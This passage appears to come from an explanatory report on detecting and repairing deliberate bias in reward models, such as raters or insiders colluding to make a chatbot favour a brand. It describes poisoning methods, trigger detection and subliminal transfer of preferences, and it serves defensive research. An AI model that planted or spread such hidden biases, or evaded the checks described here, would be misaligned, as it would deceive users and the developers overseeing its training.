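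The reward model gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of matched pairs, and PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so neither result came from a preference for the word. But a comparison doesn't record why an answer won, so the reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality.

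The researchers also tested nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and all grew when a reward model picked the best of several answers. Even reward models from other sources, which did not favor the keyword, strengthened the keyword bias because the biased answers were better. When the researchers made biased and unbiased answers equally good, the bias stopped growing.

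Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. Still, a developer who finds that a reward model favours Tesla should rule out such a link before accusing anyone. The table compares three possible causes of the preference.

| Cause | Who shows the bias | Choice between equally good answers | Effect of leaving out the group |
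|---|---|---|---|
| Colluding group | Its members | Members favour Tesla | Bias shrinks |
| Honest shared taste | People with that taste | They favour Tesla | Bias shrinks |
| The model's own answers | Nearly all raters | No preference for Tesla | Little change |

Testing raters with matched answers can clear those who merely chose the better text. But colluders who recognise the test may answer it honestly. As with agreement rates, only evidence from outside the labels can distinguish colluders from sincere Tesla fans.

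An insider could also exploit alignment tampering. Someone who writes example answers for fine-tuning could put the company's name only in the good ones, and honest raters would then unknowingly spread the bias. Investigators who looked only at raters would miss the person responsible.

Hahm and colleagues' own detector looks for prompts whose answers fall into two distinct clusters, one with higher scores. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampered model and 2 for a normal one, and the most common word pair in the flagged prompts was the trigger. But the detector had a 56% false-positive rate when used to distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without, so it can point a developer to possible tampering but can't prove it.

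### Quarantine, rollback and retraining

A developer who suspects a group of raters of colluding can first quarantine their labels, keeping them out of new training runs without deleting them. Quarantine is easy to reverse if the suspicion proves wrong, and the developer can keep paying the raters in the meantime.

If the suspicion is confirmed, flipping the suspect labels is quicker than having other raters redo them, and it can work when the problem is a visible pattern. Movva and colleagues flipped the 1,000 Arena votes that went most clearly against a refusal, then retrained a three-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no measurable loss on other tests. But colluders label most comparisons honestly, so flipping all their labels would create far more false labels than it corrected.

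Retraining the reward model doesn't repair a chatbot that has already learned from the old one. The developer has to go back to a version of the chatbot from before the group's first false label, which provenance records can identify, and repeat the later training. If the group joined in the fourth of 14 rounds of data collection, that means repeating 11 rounds. Honest labels from those rounds remain valid, but they may be less useful for training the restored chatbot because many of the answers they rate came from affected models.

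Collecting new ratings from the affected model may not stop the bias from growing. Hahm and colleagues tried this with their tampered model, adding new comparisons and retraining the reward model each round. The bias still grew quickly in the second and third rounds. By the fifth, both the bias and the quality of the answers were growing much more slowly.

The affected model may also have written training data or labelled comparisons for other models. Because of subliminal learning, removing every mention of the company from that data might not remove the preference. The danger is greatest for models built on the same base, and training methods that use less compute can increase it. Feng and colleagues trained models on 25,800 number sequences from a model told to love cats. After full fine-tuning, the new model named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With the smallest low-rank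 adapter, which trains only a small set of added weights, it did so 87% of the time. The safest course is to quarantine everything the affected model produced.

The developer should then test the repaired model on the group's prompts, with and without any suspected trigger. The quarantined comparisons should be kept for this test, since they may contain the only known examples of the trigger.
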